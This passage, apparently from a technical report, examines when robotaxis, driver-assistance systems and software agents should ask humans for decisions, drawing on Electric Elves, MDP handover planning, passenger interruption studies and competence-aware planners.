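- **The agent should take the decision back when waiting costs too much.** The test is whether the expected cost of more waiting exceeds the advantage of the human's decision over the agent's own. If costs rise steadily and the person stays equally likely to answer, it can be right to wait indefinitely. In a car, waiting costs almost nothing until the kerb is about to pass, and then the option is lost. The car therefore needs a firm deadline.
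- **Buying time helps most when an answer is moderately likely.** A person who almost never answers won't use the extra time, and one who answers quickly doesn't need it.
- **Agents ask most when the stakes are in the middle.** As the researchers raised the cost of postponing a meeting, the number of situations in which the agent asked first rose and then fell. When postponing was cheap, the agent could safely do it alone. When it was very expensive, the agent could safely rule it out.

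The last result probably holds for the blocked bay too. Nearly every rider will accept a lap that takes one minute and will walk if it takes twenty. Riders are likely to disagree about a lap of four minutes.

The figures for the Electric Elves also show how much a time limit matters. For a small meeting with the user in the office, Scerri and colleagues calculated an expected utility of 14.8 if the agent decided alone, 41.9 if it asked with a time limit, and −277 if it asked and waited indefinitely. For a large meeting in which the user was a passive participant and was away from the department, asking with a time limit and deciding alone both had an expected utility of 14.6, because the user was unlikely to reply in time for the question to help.

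A robotaxi can give its rider more time to answer by circling the block. It asks on the first approach and, if the rider doesn't answer, keeps the question on the screen during the lap. If there is still no answer on the second approach, it stops at the nearest suitable kerb. This is the strategy HDHA, with the lap as D.

The car could also slow down. At 20 km/h instead of 30, it would have 36 seconds before the kerb instead of 24, and with the answer times assumed above, r would rise from about 0.80 to 0.91. If L is 2, the gain is only about 0.22. Slowing down is worthwhile only if the total inconvenience to the rider and the people in the cars behind is less than this gain, which is unlikely on a busy street.

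The revised Electric Elves system ran for ten users between June and December 2000 and monitored nearly 700 meetings. According to Scerri and two colleagues, it never repeated the serious mistakes of the original version. All three were among the users, so this was not an independent test, but the system ran around the clock in a working office.

### Planning a handover in advance

The revised assistants chose their strategies with a Markov decision process. This is a mathematical model that lists the states a system can be in, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each transition. A computer can use it to work out which action in each state gives the highest expected reward over time.

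Vermunt's master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *A Markov Decision Process approach to human-autonomous driving control logic* (2020), applied this method to handovers, where the question is who should drive the next stretch of road rather than what a passenger prefers. The thesis was part of MEDIATOR, a project to develop a system that decides whether the human or the automation is fitter to drive.

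Each state in the model combines the current level of automation, the driver's fitness and the automation's fitness, each on a four-step scale. Vermunt chose these summary scores to keep the problem small. They produce 64 combinations, whereas ten separate factors, such as fatigue or mist, with three values each would have produced 59,049. The software plans 20 time steps ahead and replans at every step. It can do nothing, raise or lower the level of automation, try to make the driver more alert, or call for an emergency stop.

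The rewards represent comfort, and Vermunt tried three versions. One favoured as much automation as possible, another favoured human driving, and the third favoured few changes between the two, with a penalty of 100 for each change instead of 10. The simulated car behaved very differently under each version, although the road and the driver were the same.

Vermunt compared the planner with simple rules that planned only one step ahead. In the main scenario of 120 time steps, the car using the simple rules called for an emergency stop at step 47. The automation was becoming unfit to drive while the driver was still inattentive, and no safe move was left. The planner had predicted this, so it alerted the driver earlier and began lowering the level of automation in time.

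The planner did less well when handovers could fail. Vermunt ran the same scenario with 81 combinations of settings, varying each attempt's chance of changing the automation level and the number of attempts a change might need. The simple rules led to an emergency stop at step 14 in every run. The planner completed the scenario only if a change in one direction needed no more than one attempt and a change in the other no more than three, a condition that 18 of the 81 combinations met. (The thesis is inconsistent about which direction had to be faster.) In a separate scenario with an optional stretch of automated driving, the planner sometimes never switched the automation on, because the handover back to the driver might fail.

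All of this happened in a simulator, with no human drivers. The planner received worst-case forecasts that always came true. Vermunt warns that a real car that always assumed the worst might constantly call for emergency stops. The simulated driver also could not choose a level of automation, which many real drivers would want to do.

Planning ahead should also help with consultations. If the state included the distance to the bay and whether the rider had answered, a planner could ask while the car could still reach the side entrance. A rule that compares only the currently available options would miss that chance.

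### Where the numbers come from

Calculating with p, c and L is easy once someone has estimated them. Horvitz's team trained LookOut on about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to scheduling, and the program kept learning from its user's actions. A robotaxi company could similarly count how often riders at a certain stop moved the drop-off or asked the car to pull ahead. It could also learn from the answers to earlier questions, as planners that learn from human approvals do. But such data don't distinguish riders who disliked a walk but said nothing from riders who didn't mind it. The car also gets no answers in situations where it never asks, so an operator may have to ask a few riders anyway to check its estimates.

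Errors in p can substantially increase the expected loss. Suppose the car puts p at 0.9 when the correct figure is 0.7. The result is a missed consultation, in which the car stops short without asking, at an expected loss of 3, when asking would have reduced the loss to about 1.6. If the car puts p at 0.8 when the correct figure is 0.95, it asks at an expected loss of 1.1, when stopping short without asking would have reduced the loss to 0.5. This consultation is needless because the answer could not improve the outcome enough to justify the interruption. Calibrated prediction sets, which are lists of options built to include the right one at a chosen rate, are one way to limit such errors.

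The costs are harder to measure than p. Researchers could ask riders how many minutes of extra travel they would accept to avoid a 60-metre walk. The cost of a question could depend on its length. In one test in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, the cost of a message was zero up to a word limit, then rose to 1 at twice the limit.

Designers can also set the two thresholds directly, without estimating costs, as Horvitz allowed LookOut's users to do. He points out that this still assumes certain costs without stating them. For example, if c is 1 and r is 0.8, having the car ask between 0.3 and 0.9 implies that a wrong detour costs about 4.2 and a wrong short stop 12.5. If the designer thinks a wrong short stop is far worse than that for some riders, the upper threshold is too low.

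A car that relies on the average harm of a wrong stop will ask some riders too rarely. Suppose the harm of a wrong short stop is 60 for one rider in twenty and 10 for everyone else. The average is 12.5, and a car that uses it will stop asking at p = 0.9. For the rider who faces the greater harm, it should keep asking up to p = 0.98. More data about the average rider won't solve this, because the car needs information about the person on board. The simplest way to get it is to let riders record an access need in the app before the trip.

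### Riders who answer badly

Scerri and colleagues assumed that any answer users gave was correct. The rule for the blocked bay is a little more cautious because r counts only correct answers, but it treats a wrong answer the same as no answer. A wrong answer is worse, because the car follows it instead of its own best guess.

When p is 0.5, circling without asking has an expected loss of 2. Suppose that 80% of riders answer correctly, 10% don't answer and 10% tap the wrong option. If wrong taps are equally likely whatever the rider wants, following one has an average loss of 7. The expected loss from asking is then 1 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × 7, or 1.9. Asking is still slightly better, but it has lost nearly all of its advantage. If 15% of riders tap the wrong option and 5% don't answer, the expected loss rises to 2.15 and the car should not ask.

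Riders may tap the wrong option because they are distracted, or because they can't see what lies between the kerb and the door. A better description of the options reduces such mistakes, and a button to change the answer lets riders correct them while both options are still open.

A question can also be unhelpful even if the rider answers it correctly. Suppose p is 0.5 and the car asks, "Do you have heavy luggage?" A "yes" lowers p to 0.3 and a "no" raises it to 0.7. Both are below 0.71, so the car will circle in either case, and the question interrupts the rider without changing what the car does. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) states a related condition for software assistants in general. If an answer doesn't change what the assistant believes, what it is allowed to do, or the value of its later actions, the information is worth nothing, although asking may still be polite. "Shall I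 stop here or go round the block?" is better than the luggage question because each answer leads to a different manoeuvre.

If several questions are possible, the car can calculate the value of each. In *Value of Information* (2026), an AI agent subtracts a penalty for asking from each question's expected gain, then asks the question with the highest result. When no result is positive, the agent stops asking and acts.

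### Repeated questions

A question that is reasonable by itself can be unreasonable as the fifth of the trip. The assistant that postponed a meeting almost 50 times had the same flaw, because it did not account for how small delays added up for everyone else. In the revised version, Scerri and colleagues increased the penalty for repeated delays and effectively banned a fourth.

A car could treat its questions in the same way. If the first question of a trip has a penalty of 1 and the penalty doubles with each later question, the third has a penalty of 4. At the blocked bay, r × L never exceeds about 2.29, so the car would not ask a third question of this kind. It might still ask a third question about something more important, such as a road closure that will make the rider miss a train.

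*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) looks at several tasks that share one person's attention. If an agent searches for missing information itself, the person stays free to help with another task, although the search takes time and may fail. A robotaxi should therefore check its kerb data before it asks the rider anything that the data could answer, such as whether there is a ramp at the next corner.

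If the car stores answers, each one is worth more. For a commuter who goes to the same station every weekday, one answer may remove the need to ask on each of the next ten trips. Asking can then be worthwhile even when the answer would not justify the interruption on today's trip alone.

### Safety limits outside the calculation

A car that chooses actions by weighing penalties against each other will take any action if the alternatives have large enough penalties. Suppose an engineer gives stopping in a fire lane a penalty of 100. A rider's wish to get out there could outweigh that penalty if the wish is strong enough or the car overestimates it. A penalty of 10,000 makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

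Vermunt's model has a safety budget separate from the reward. Any step into an unsafe state would exceed the whole budget, so the planner cannot choose it however comfortable the result would be. Vermunt considered giving unsafe states a very large negative reward instead, but rejected the idea because it would be hard to guarantee that the planner never found a way around it. The budget's guarantee is only as reliable as the estimates of who is fit to drive, and Vermunt leaves open how much uncertainty in those estimates is acceptable.

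Scerri and colleagues added similar limits at the request of users, who could forbid an assistant to take certain actions or require it to take them. Some users banned meetings at lunchtime. Others required the assistant to ask them in certain situations, regardless of the calculation's result. A robotaxi could similarly let a rider require it always to ask before stopping away from the door.

For the blocked bay, the car should therefore apply the rule only to lawful and safe options, and count delays to other road users against each option. If only one option remains, no answer can change what the car does, so it should send a notification instead of a question.

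## When to speak: the When2Talk experiment on interrupting passengers

The penalty for asking a question, c in the calculations above, depends partly on when the car asks. The car can sometimes reduce it by waiting for a better moment, but the car gets closer to the blocked bay while it waits. Hamid and colleagues tested whether passengers prefer a car that chooses when to speak, and their test cases included a blocked drop-off.

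### Speaking at once, later or not at all

In the experiment, 41 people sat in the virtual front passenger seat of a Level 4 car. They wore a headset that showed a simulated street but let them see their hands and a real smartphone. They sometimes watched the road and sometimes used the phone, either to do a counting task with breaks for advertisements or to watch a video without a break.

Each participant rode under two policies, and about half started with each. Under the event-triggered policy, the car spoke as soon as an event occurred. Under the context-sensitive policy, it spoke at once, waited 20 seconds or stayed silent, depending on how important the event was and what the passenger was doing. The recording for each event was the same under both policies, so the wording could not explain a difference in the ratings.

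After each event, participants rated from 1 to 7 the car's decision to speak, wait or stay silent. They rated how appropriate the decision was, how much the communication had interrupted them unnecessarily, how much they trusted the decision, and how much the communication had helped them understand the event. The table shows the mean ratings, first for the event-triggered policy and then for the context-sensitive one. Bold marks differences that were statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

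| Event | Passenger's activity | Context-sensitive policy | Appropriate | Interrupting | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | Watching the road | Silent | 4.66 → 4.46 | **3.68 → 1.49** | **4.71 → 2.39** |
| Work zone | Watching the road | Silent | 4.37 → 4.61 | **3.90 → 1.63** | **3.85 → 2.51** |
| Emergency vehicle | Counting task | Speaks at once | 6.05 → 6.07 | **1.90 → 2.46** | 5.88 → 5.93 |
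| Later arrival time | Counting task | Waits 20 seconds | **4.17 → 5.20** | **4.02 → 2.56** | 3.98 → 4.22 |
| Blocked drop-off | Video | Waits 20 seconds | **4.05 → 5.00** | **4.34 → 2.51** | 5.10 → 4.78 |
| Mild slowdown | Video | Silent | **3.68 → 5.20** | **4.39 → 2.20** | **3.56 → 2.44** |

For the blocked drop-off, participants found the later message more appropriate and much less interrupting. Their trust in the decision (4.73 and 5.00) and their ratings of the message's usefulness did not differ significantly between the two timings. The delay may still have made the message less useful, because a drop of 0.3 points can easily go undetected in an experiment with 41 people.

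Across all six events, the context-sensitive policy raised appropriateness from 4.50 to 5.09 and reduced interruption from 3.71 to 2.14. Trust barely changed, at 4.95 and 4.96. Usefulness fell from 4.51 to 3.71, mainly because of the three events where the car stayed silent. When participants rated each policy as a whole, they found the context-sensitive one less disruptive, but not significantly more appropriate, trustworthy or satisfying.

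For the emergency vehicle, the car spoke at once under both policies, but participants rated the message 0.56 points more interrupting under the context-sensitive policy, perhaps because a voice is more noticeable on a quieter ride. Differences of about half a point can therefore arise even when the timing is the same. The 1.83-point reduction for the blocked drop-off is more than three times as large.

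The reason the delay helped is less clear. With the 20-second delay, the message about the later arrival time came at a break in the counting task. The message about the blocked drop-off interrupted the video with or without the delay. Perhaps passengers found news about the drop-off more relevant nearer the end of the trip, but the experiment did not test this.

The experiment also paired each event with only one activity. Passengers heard about the blocked drop-off only while watching a video, so the ratings can't separate the effect of the event from the effect of the video. The researchers chose the car's response to each event in advance, and no software had to recognise what the passenger was doing. The results therefore support choosing when to speak, but they don't show that a car could make that choice reliably.

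### A message that needed no answer

Hamid and colleagues do not print the wording of the drop-off message, but it was only a notification, so the participants had no choice to make. They could not have picked another kerb even if they had heard about the blockage without the 20-second delay. The usefulness rating covered only whether the message helped them understand the event, and a message can do that even after the car has passed the last good alternative.

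A question probably also interrupts people more than the ratings suggest. The passenger has to listen, compare the options and reply, and may have to stop the film. To estimate c, a robotaxi company would have to repeat the experiment with real questions.

The ride paused after each event so that participants could fill in the questionnaire, and nobody had to walk. A rider who approves of a late message in a simulator may feel differently after carrying a suitcase 60 metres in the rain. The 41 participants were between 19 and 30 years old, 31 were men, and 33 had no experience of automated vehicles. Their ratings may not apply to older riders, who are more likely to find the walk difficult.

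### Passengers who want to hear at once

Before the rides, participants rated their trust in automated vehicles, again from 1 to 7, and the average was 3.51. Those with more trust tended to favour the context-sensitive policy more strongly. The correlation between prior trust and the difference in appropriateness ratings was .79, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. For the two delayed events alone, it was .71.

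Prior trust was not significantly related to the difference in perceived interruption. People with little trust apparently noticed the interruptions too, but were more willing to accept them in return for information. One participant said that an immediate message about the emergency vehicle "confirms that the car noticed the event too". Another accepted a delay as long as the information still arrived.

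A correlation of .79 is very high for a single question asked before a ride, so other researchers should try to replicate it. If it holds, one fixed delay will suit some passengers badly. A rider on their first robotaxi trip may worry if the car slows near a blocked bay and says nothing for 20 seconds.

Some participants suggested that the car should acknowledge an important event briefly and give the details later. At the blocked bay, it could say, "The bay is blocked, and I'm checking where else we can stop", then ask its question when the rider looks up. This would reassure a nervous rider, but it would also interrupt everyone twice. It makes most sense when the car needs extra time anyway, for instance to check whether another bay is free.

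### Good moments to speak to a driver

A driver's availability depends much more on the road. In *Is Now A Good Time?*, Semmens, Martelaro and colleagues (2019) had 63 people drive an ordinary car around a 26-kilometre route in traffic. Every 30 to 120 seconds, a recorded voice asked them, "Is now a good time?" The researchers had told them to imagine that the car had non-urgent information for them. Drivers could stay silent if answering felt unsafe.

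Drivers answered yes in 77.9% of 2,734 cases. Good moments included driving straight at a steady speed and waiting at a red light. Bad moments included merging, turning across traffic and working out the route. When drivers had left the planned route, the share of negative answers rose from 19% to 33%. Pedestrians and cyclists also made drivers less willing to listen, even when the car was slowing down or standing still.

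Several of these difficulties occur together near a destination. In the last 300 metres, the driver may be braking, looking for the entrance and watching people step off the kerb. A Level 2 car with a question about a full car park should therefore ask its driver before the final turns, or at a red light on the way.

The car cannot reliably identify good moments from its own movements. Semmens and colleagues trained a model on speed, steering, braking and accelerator use. When they set it to recognise 80% of the bad moments, it would have allowed the car to speak in only 35% of the good ones. Adding the next three seconds of driving data, which a real car would not have, improved the model only somewhat. The model had no information about a cyclist beside the car or a driver who was lost in thought.

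Drivers may also misjudge their own availability. Kim et al. (2019) note that these studies rely on subjective measures, such as the driver's preference. A driver may want to talk when it would be dangerous. A later project on the same data, also called *Is Now a Good Time?*, added safety ratings from other people to look for overconfident drivers. It also combined data from the car with video and physiological measurements to predict the drivers' answers.

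### Good moments to speak to someone who isn't driving

*Non-Emergency Notification Timing for Drivers Doing Non-Driving-Related Tasks in Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, Gupta and Martelaro, 2025) adapted this method to a simulated self-driving car. On four days, 22 people sat at a desktop simulator while the car drove itself for most of a 25-minute trip. On the first day they chose their own activity. On the others they played a game, watched video lectures or read stories on a tablet, and could earn money by doing well. At random moments a sound prompted them to say whether it was a good time for a notification.

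Participants said yes in 63.4% of 700 cases, but individuals ranged from never to always. Wang and colleagues found four kinds of reasons for their answers. Some people were always available. Some did not want a message whenever they were busy with their activity, and others did not want one only during its difficult parts. A fourth group went by how they felt, and did not want one when they were tired or deeply absorbed.

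A car could ask riders in the app which of these descriptions fits them. It would not have to guess when to speak to people who are always available, and it could wait for a break with those who dislike interruptions only at difficult points. The fourth group would remain hard to predict.

The researchers also trained a model to find good moments from eye movements, head position, tablet use and data from the simulated car. They left out three participants who had always said yes. When set to be cautious, the model correctly identified 169 of the remaining 347 good moments and wrongly classed 42 of 256 bad moments as good. About 80% of its messages would therefore have arrived at a good time, compared with 57.5% for moments chosen at random.

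When the model had no earlier data from a person, the 80% fell to about 72%. This is a particular problem for robotaxis, which often carry people for the first time. The cautious setting also missed more than half of the good moments. A maintenance reminder can wait for the next good moment, but a rider who needs to choose a kerb may not get another one.

The experiment also measured how long people took to notice the sound. Those watching a video took 5.97 seconds on average, compared with 4.10 for those playing the game and 3.88 for those reading. The sound began quietly, repeated every three seconds and grew louder, so a clear voice might have attracted their attention sooner. At 30 km/h, a car travels about 50 metres in six seconds, so a rider watching a film may miss that much of the approach before starting to think about the question.

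### How far the car travels while it waits

The car can delay a question only while the alternatives are still ahead of it. A 20-second delay brings it about 167 metres closer to the bay at 30 km/h, and about 278 metres closer at 50 km/h, which is nearly the whole distance in the original example.

In the station example, the car must commit to the nearby kerb 100 metres before the bay. The effect of the delay depends on when the car learns of the van. At 30 km/h, the rider has the following time to answer.

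| Option | Van reported at 1,500 metres, car asks at once | Same report, car waits 20 seconds | Van detected at 300 metres, car asks at once | Same detection, car waits 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side entrance | 84 seconds | 64 seconds | None | None |
| Kerb 60 metres short of the bay | 168 seconds | 148 seconds | 24 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Lap of the block | 178 seconds | 158 seconds | 34 seconds | 14 seconds |

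With the early report, the car can wait for a pause in the film with almost no harm. If riders take 15 seconds on average to answer, as assumed earlier, the delay lowers the chance of an answer in time for the side entrance only from 99.6% to 98.6%.

With the late detection, the same 20-second delay cuts the chance of an answer before the car must commit to the kerb from about 80% to 23%. Suppose the rider is equally likely to prefer walking or circling, and the losses are the same as before. Asking at once then has an expected loss of 1.40. Asking after 20 seconds has an expected loss of 1.53 even if the later question doesn't interrupt the rider at all, so no improvement in the rider's mood can justify the delay.

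The car can calculate how long it may hold back a question:

longest wait = time until the option closes − time the rider needs to answer

If the company allows riders 24 seconds to answer, the car that detects the van at 300 metres must speak immediately, because the kerb will only be an option for another 24 seconds. The car with the early report can wait up to 60 seconds before it asks about the side entrance. A car would need information about the van roughly 467 metres before the bay to wait 20 seconds and still give riders 24 seconds to answer about the kerb.

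Within this limit, the car can look for a good moment and speak as soon as it finds one. If none comes, it should ask when the limit runs out, provided the answer is still worth the interruption. Unlike with the fixed delay that Hamid and colleagues tested, a rider who looks up after five seconds doesn't have to wait another fifteen.

A red light gives the rider time to answer while the car stays where it is. If the robotaxi stops for 30 seconds at a light 150 metres before the bay, the rider has 30 more seconds before the car reaches it. For the supervising driver of a Level 2 car, a red light is also one of the moments that drivers in the road study liked best for interruptions. A connected car that receives traffic-light timings could plan to ask its question during the stop.

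### Showing the question before saying it

The car could also show the options on a screen immediately and ask aloud later. Riders who look up early would then have the full time to choose, and the others would hear the question while they could still choose the kerb. *What and When to Explain?*, a study of car passengers on public roads, found that a visual display of what the car had detected improved trust and awareness of the situation without adding to mental effort. Its displays explained the driving and did not ask for a decision, so a list of kerbs to choose from might take more effort.

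A rider watching a film on a phone may not notice the car's screen, so the robotaxi's app could show the options in a small banner on the phone. Hamid and colleagues tested only spoken messages and suggest comparing them with other forms, which would show whether a banner disturbs the rider less than speech.

If there is too little time to ask a proper question, the car can announce its plan and let the rider object: "I'll stop just before the bay. Tap here if you'd rather go round the block." A rider who agrees doesn't have to do anything. *ProVoice* (Susak, Liu and colleagues, 2026) included this option in a virtual-reality study of a voice assistant that suggested a different parking place. The study had five levels of automation, from a driver who did everything to an assistant that acted alone. At one level the assistant needed the driver's approval, and at the next it went ahead unless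 the driver objected.

The 19 participants drove the simulated car themselves and had a short period to answer the assistant by voice. They gave ratings after each drive, and in one condition software used these to adjust the level of automation, the volume and the visual signals. Mental demand fell over the drives, while predictability and usefulness rose. Some of this improvement may have come from practice, because the participants faced the same situation repeatedly.

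Susak and colleagues chose parking because drivers in an earlier road study had accepted 95% of such suggestions. If robotaxi riders agreed with the car that often, most requests for their approval would be unnecessary. The car could instead announce its plan and offer a button to object, so most riders wouldn't have to make a decision. But it would also carry out the plan if a rider missed the message, so it should use this method only when the planned stop is acceptable for the person on board.

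## A blocked lane: asking the driver to help with a manoeuvre

Announcing a plan and going ahead unless somebody objects may be good enough for choosing a parking place, but it is too risky for driving into the oncoming lane, because the driver's silence may mean that they haven't looked. Suppose a Level 2 car comes up behind a truck parked in its lane on a two-way street. The truck hides the road ahead from the car's sensors, and the only way past is across the centre line. The car can wait, hand over the driving, or ask the driver for help and do the steering itself.

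Waiting is a reasonable default here, because the car loses no options by standing behind the truck while the driver thinks. However, the driver's answer goes out of date within seconds. Suppose the car needs eight seconds to get past the truck and back into its lane. A vehicle coming the other way at 50 km/h covers 111 metres in that time, so at least that much road must be free beyond the point where the car returns to its lane. If the car pulls out three seconds after the driver looked, the driver would have needed to see another 42 metres of free road. Once the driver approves, the car therefore has to start almost at once or ask again.

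### What the driver can supply without steering

*Human-Vehicle Cooperation on Prediction-Level* (Wang, Weisswange and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes four levels at which a person and an automated car can cooperate: perception, prediction, planning and control. Cooperation on control means sharing the steering or the pedals. At the other three levels, the driver can help while the car does all the steering.

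| What the driver supplies | Example at the parked truck | What the car does with it | Harm if the driver is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact (perception) | "They're unloading it" | Stops expecting the truck to move off | An unnecessary pass or detour |
| A warning (prediction) | "That cyclist is about to pull out" | Leaves room for the cyclist | Unnecessary braking or waiting |
| A choice of manoeuvre (planning) | "Turn round and take the next street" | Plans and drives the detour | A longer trip |
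| An approval (planning) | "The road is clear, go" | Enters the oncoming lane | Possibly a head-on collision |

The car can act on a warning after a single tap, because a warning makes it more cautious. An approval makes the car less cautious, so the car should treat the approval as only one of several conditions for pulling out.

In 2021, Colley, Walch and colleagues tested a concept called ORIAS, in which drivers told the car by voice what an unrecognised object was. *Hybrid Eyes* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2022) reports that people in the driving simulator found ORIAS easy to use and mostly gave correct answers, but had little time to answer when the car was moving fast. The concept depends on the car detecting that it has failed to recognise something. If the software confidently classes the parked truck as a truck waiting in traffic, the car won't ask. A blocked view is easier to detect,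 because the car can calculate from the truck's position which part of the road its sensors don't cover.

Detjen, Geisler and Schneegass (2019), in *Maneuver-based Driving for Intervention in Autonomous Cars*, suggested that people give commands such as "overtake" or "stop at the next parking lot" instead of correcting the steering. Because the possible manoeuvres depend on the place and the speed, they proposed marking the available ones on the windscreen. They also described a case in which a blocked road makes the destination unreachable and the person must name a new destination. Their workshop paper poses research questions and reports no experiment.

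Wang and colleagues point out that the manoeuvres offered in a menu may have little to do with the driver's reason for intervening. A driver who worries that somebody will open the truck's door might choose "wait" because the menu has no entry for "pass, but leave more room".

*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes how a driver could make such an adjustment, using the example of a self-parking car that is about to roll onto the soil around a tree. The driver can pause the car, take over for a moment, or tell it to change direction further from the tree this time. Each intervention ends by itself, so the driver can't forget to switch the automation back to normal. At the truck, the car could accept "leave more room" for this one pass and then return to its usual distance.

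### Warning the car about another vehicle

Of these four kinds of help, Honda's European research institute has studied warnings most closely. Its researchers worked with motorway software that predicts whether a vehicle in the next lane is about to cut in. The software bases its predictions on positions, speeds and accelerations, so it can miss things that are obvious to a person. For example, a truck in a merging lane that is about to end has to move over soon, but the software predicts that it will continue straight ahead.

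In the first simulator study, participants looked at a dangerous vehicle and said "Watch out", and an experimenter secretly made the car slow down or change lanes. Participants found this useful, but speaking took too long, and they wanted to see what the car was planning.

For the 2021 version, Wang and colleagues connected the warning to working software. When the driver looks at the truck and presses a button, the software sets the truck's probability of changing lanes to 100%. The planner then chooses the response as usual, so the driver doesn't have to decide between braking and changing lanes, or check whether the next lane is free.

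The researchers tried this themselves in three simulated scenes. In one, a van was about to join the motorway and another vehicle blocked the car from moving left. When the driver warned the car, it slowed smoothly to let the van in, whereas without a warning it braked hard when the van entered its lane. The researchers argue that a driver's warning cannot compromise safety, because the car still chooses its own manoeuvre. This is plausible for the car's own path, but a false warning could make it brake in front of somebody who doesn't expect it.

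*Hybrid Eyes* then tested the idea on 15 people, 13 of them men, with an average age of 34. Each rode through three simulator sessions of about 12 minutes and could warn the car only in the second, by looking at a vehicle and tapping the steering wheel twice. The scenes, chosen to be hard for the software, included merging traffic, tailgating and a drunk driver. A screen showed the vehicles the car had detected, its planned path and any cut-in it predicted.

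Participants gave about ten warnings each, and these improved the driving. The car followed another vehicle by less than two seconds 4.8 times on average, down from 7.0 without warnings, and the total time it spent that close fell by a fifth. Even so, participants' ratings of the experience and their trust in the system did not differ significantly between sessions with and without warnings.

The interviews suggest why. Only 48.7% of the warnings changed what the car did, and 11 of the 15 participants said that its behaviour after their input was sometimes unclear. Nine found it annoying or confusing when they selected a vehicle and nothing noticeable happened. Sometimes the car already had enough room. In other cases the software ignored the warning because the vehicle was more than 100 metres away, or because it predicted that no one would cross the lane markings before the merging area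 began. The participants couldn't tell these cases apart, and some repeated their warnings.

Participants also had trouble judging when a warning would help, because they didn't know whether the car had already noticed the danger. Four participants felt obliged to keep interacting, which made them doubt whether the car could manage alone. If the car asks for help, the driver at least knows that it needs some. The car should still acknowledge the driver's answer. If the driver approves the pass but the car stays put because it has detected a cyclist, it should tell the driver about the cyclist. Otherwise, the driver may approve again or grab the wheel.

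The software in these experiments did not use merging signs or map information, so a car that does would benefit less from the same warnings. The steering was also unstable at times, and the researchers excluded 20 of roughly 135 clips. Both problems limit how well the numbers apply to today's cars, but drivers of newer cars would probably also be confused if the car didn't respond and didn't explain why.

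### Learning which obstacles still need a question

A driver who has to approve every pass will soon find the car tiresome. Ideally, the car would learn to ask only about obstacles it can't handle alone. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes a planner that learns this from the driver's responses. It can carry out each manoeuvre at one of four levels of autonomy, which differ from the SAE levels.

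| Level of autonomy | What happens at the parked truck | What the planner can learn from |
|---|---|---|
| None | The driver steers past it | How the driver handles it |
| Verified | The car asks, and passes only with approval | Approval or refusal |
| Supervised | The car passes while the driver watches | Whether the driver overrides it |
| Unsupervised | The car passes without human involvement | No human feedback |

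Under verified autonomy the car consults the driver, whereas moving to no autonomy hands the driving over to them. A car could use unsupervised autonomy on an empty road and switch to verified autonomy when it reaches a truck 200 metres further on.

The planner combines three models. One describes the road and the likely results of each manoeuvre, another lists the levels of autonomy the car may use in each situation, and the third predicts how the driver will respond and how much effort the response will take. From these, the planner calculates the plan that reaches the destination at the lowest expected cost, including the driver's effort. Every action in the plan must be at a level permitted for it, a condition that *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (2020) states formally.

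Some invented costs show how the answers change the plan. Suppose a handover costs the driver 5 units of effort and answering a question costs 1. If the driver refuses, the car hands over, which costs another 5. With a as the probability of approval:

expected cost of asking = 1 + (1 − a) × 5

Asking then has a lower average penalty than an immediate handover if a is above 0.2. At first the planner has only a rough estimate of a. If the driver approves 95% of passes around parked delivery vans, the average penalty for asking is 1.25, so the car keeps asking. If the driver approves only 10% of passes around road works on a bend, the average penalty is 5.5, and the car should hand over there without asking.

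The planner may also consider a level of autonomy that it isn't yet allowed to use. Suppose it assigns a penalty of 0.5 to having the driver watch the car pass and a penalty of 5 to each override, and that the driver would have to override the car one time in twenty. Supervised autonomy would then carry an average penalty of 0.75, less than asking each time. Before trying it, the car has to ask a person to change its permissions, a safeguard that Basich and colleagues call gated exploration. The driver therefore decides both whether the car may pass this van and whether it may pass such vans in future without asking.

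In Basich and colleagues' simulated driving test, an obstacle blocked the car's lane, and the car could not see all of the oncoming traffic until it edged out. Another vehicle could then move up into the space it had left and stop it from going back. The researchers therefore gave the car different options before and after it entered the oncoming lane. Before entering, it could ask the driver or hand over control. Once in the lane, it could no longer safely stop to wait for an answer, so it could only continue under supervision or hand over control.

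The expected cost of getting past the obstacle fell steadily over repeated attempts, as the planner got better at predicting the driver's responses and gained permission for more suitable levels. The researchers limited what it could carry over between situations. Approval when an oncoming vehicle was far away did not lead it to predict approval at any other distance, but it could apply what it had learned on one street to another of the same kind.

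Basich and colleagues found the same pattern with a simulated delivery robot that had to cross roads and open doors on a campus. The robot asked for approval for 45.8% of its actions in the first episode and for none by episode 150. By then, a person carried out 12.5% of the actions, and the robot did the rest unsupervised. Learning this took about 275 responses, averaged over ten trials. The robot stopped asking because asking was not worthwhile on that route. The researchers don't expect this in every setting, and a planner for a car could well always ask about some obstacles.

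The method depends on the car making the distinctions that matter to the driver. Suppose a driver approves passing delivery vans but refuses to pass school buses, and the software classes both as large vehicles. The driver is consistent, but the answers look random because the software doesn't separate the two. *Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022) adds a procedure that uses such feedback to divide the planner's categories more finely, without asking the driver for anything extra. The paper also reports what it calls a preliminary test of the approach on a prototype car.

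### When passing means breaking a rule

The question is harder if the centre line is solid, because traffic law may forbid the car to cross even when it has a clear view and enough time. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 experts about a similar case for *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*. Twelve worked in academia and six in industry, in fields that included motion planning, ethics, law and traffic psychology.

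The interviews began with open questions about what an automated car should consider when planning a manoeuvre. The researchers sorted the answers into 13 categories of reasons, including safety, traffic law, fairness, efficiency, comfort, local driving customs and the environment. The experts then watched a video in which a passenger is on the way to an important meeting and will be on time if the car keeps its speed. The car catches up with a cyclist riding half as fast. A double yellow line forbids overtaking and no passing zone is in sight, but the opposite lane is empty.

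The researchers asked what would happen next, and some experts also volunteered what should happen. Those who expected the car to stay behind the cyclist mostly cited traffic law and safety. Five experts described the driver taking control to overtake, in some cases because the driver would be late or frustrated.

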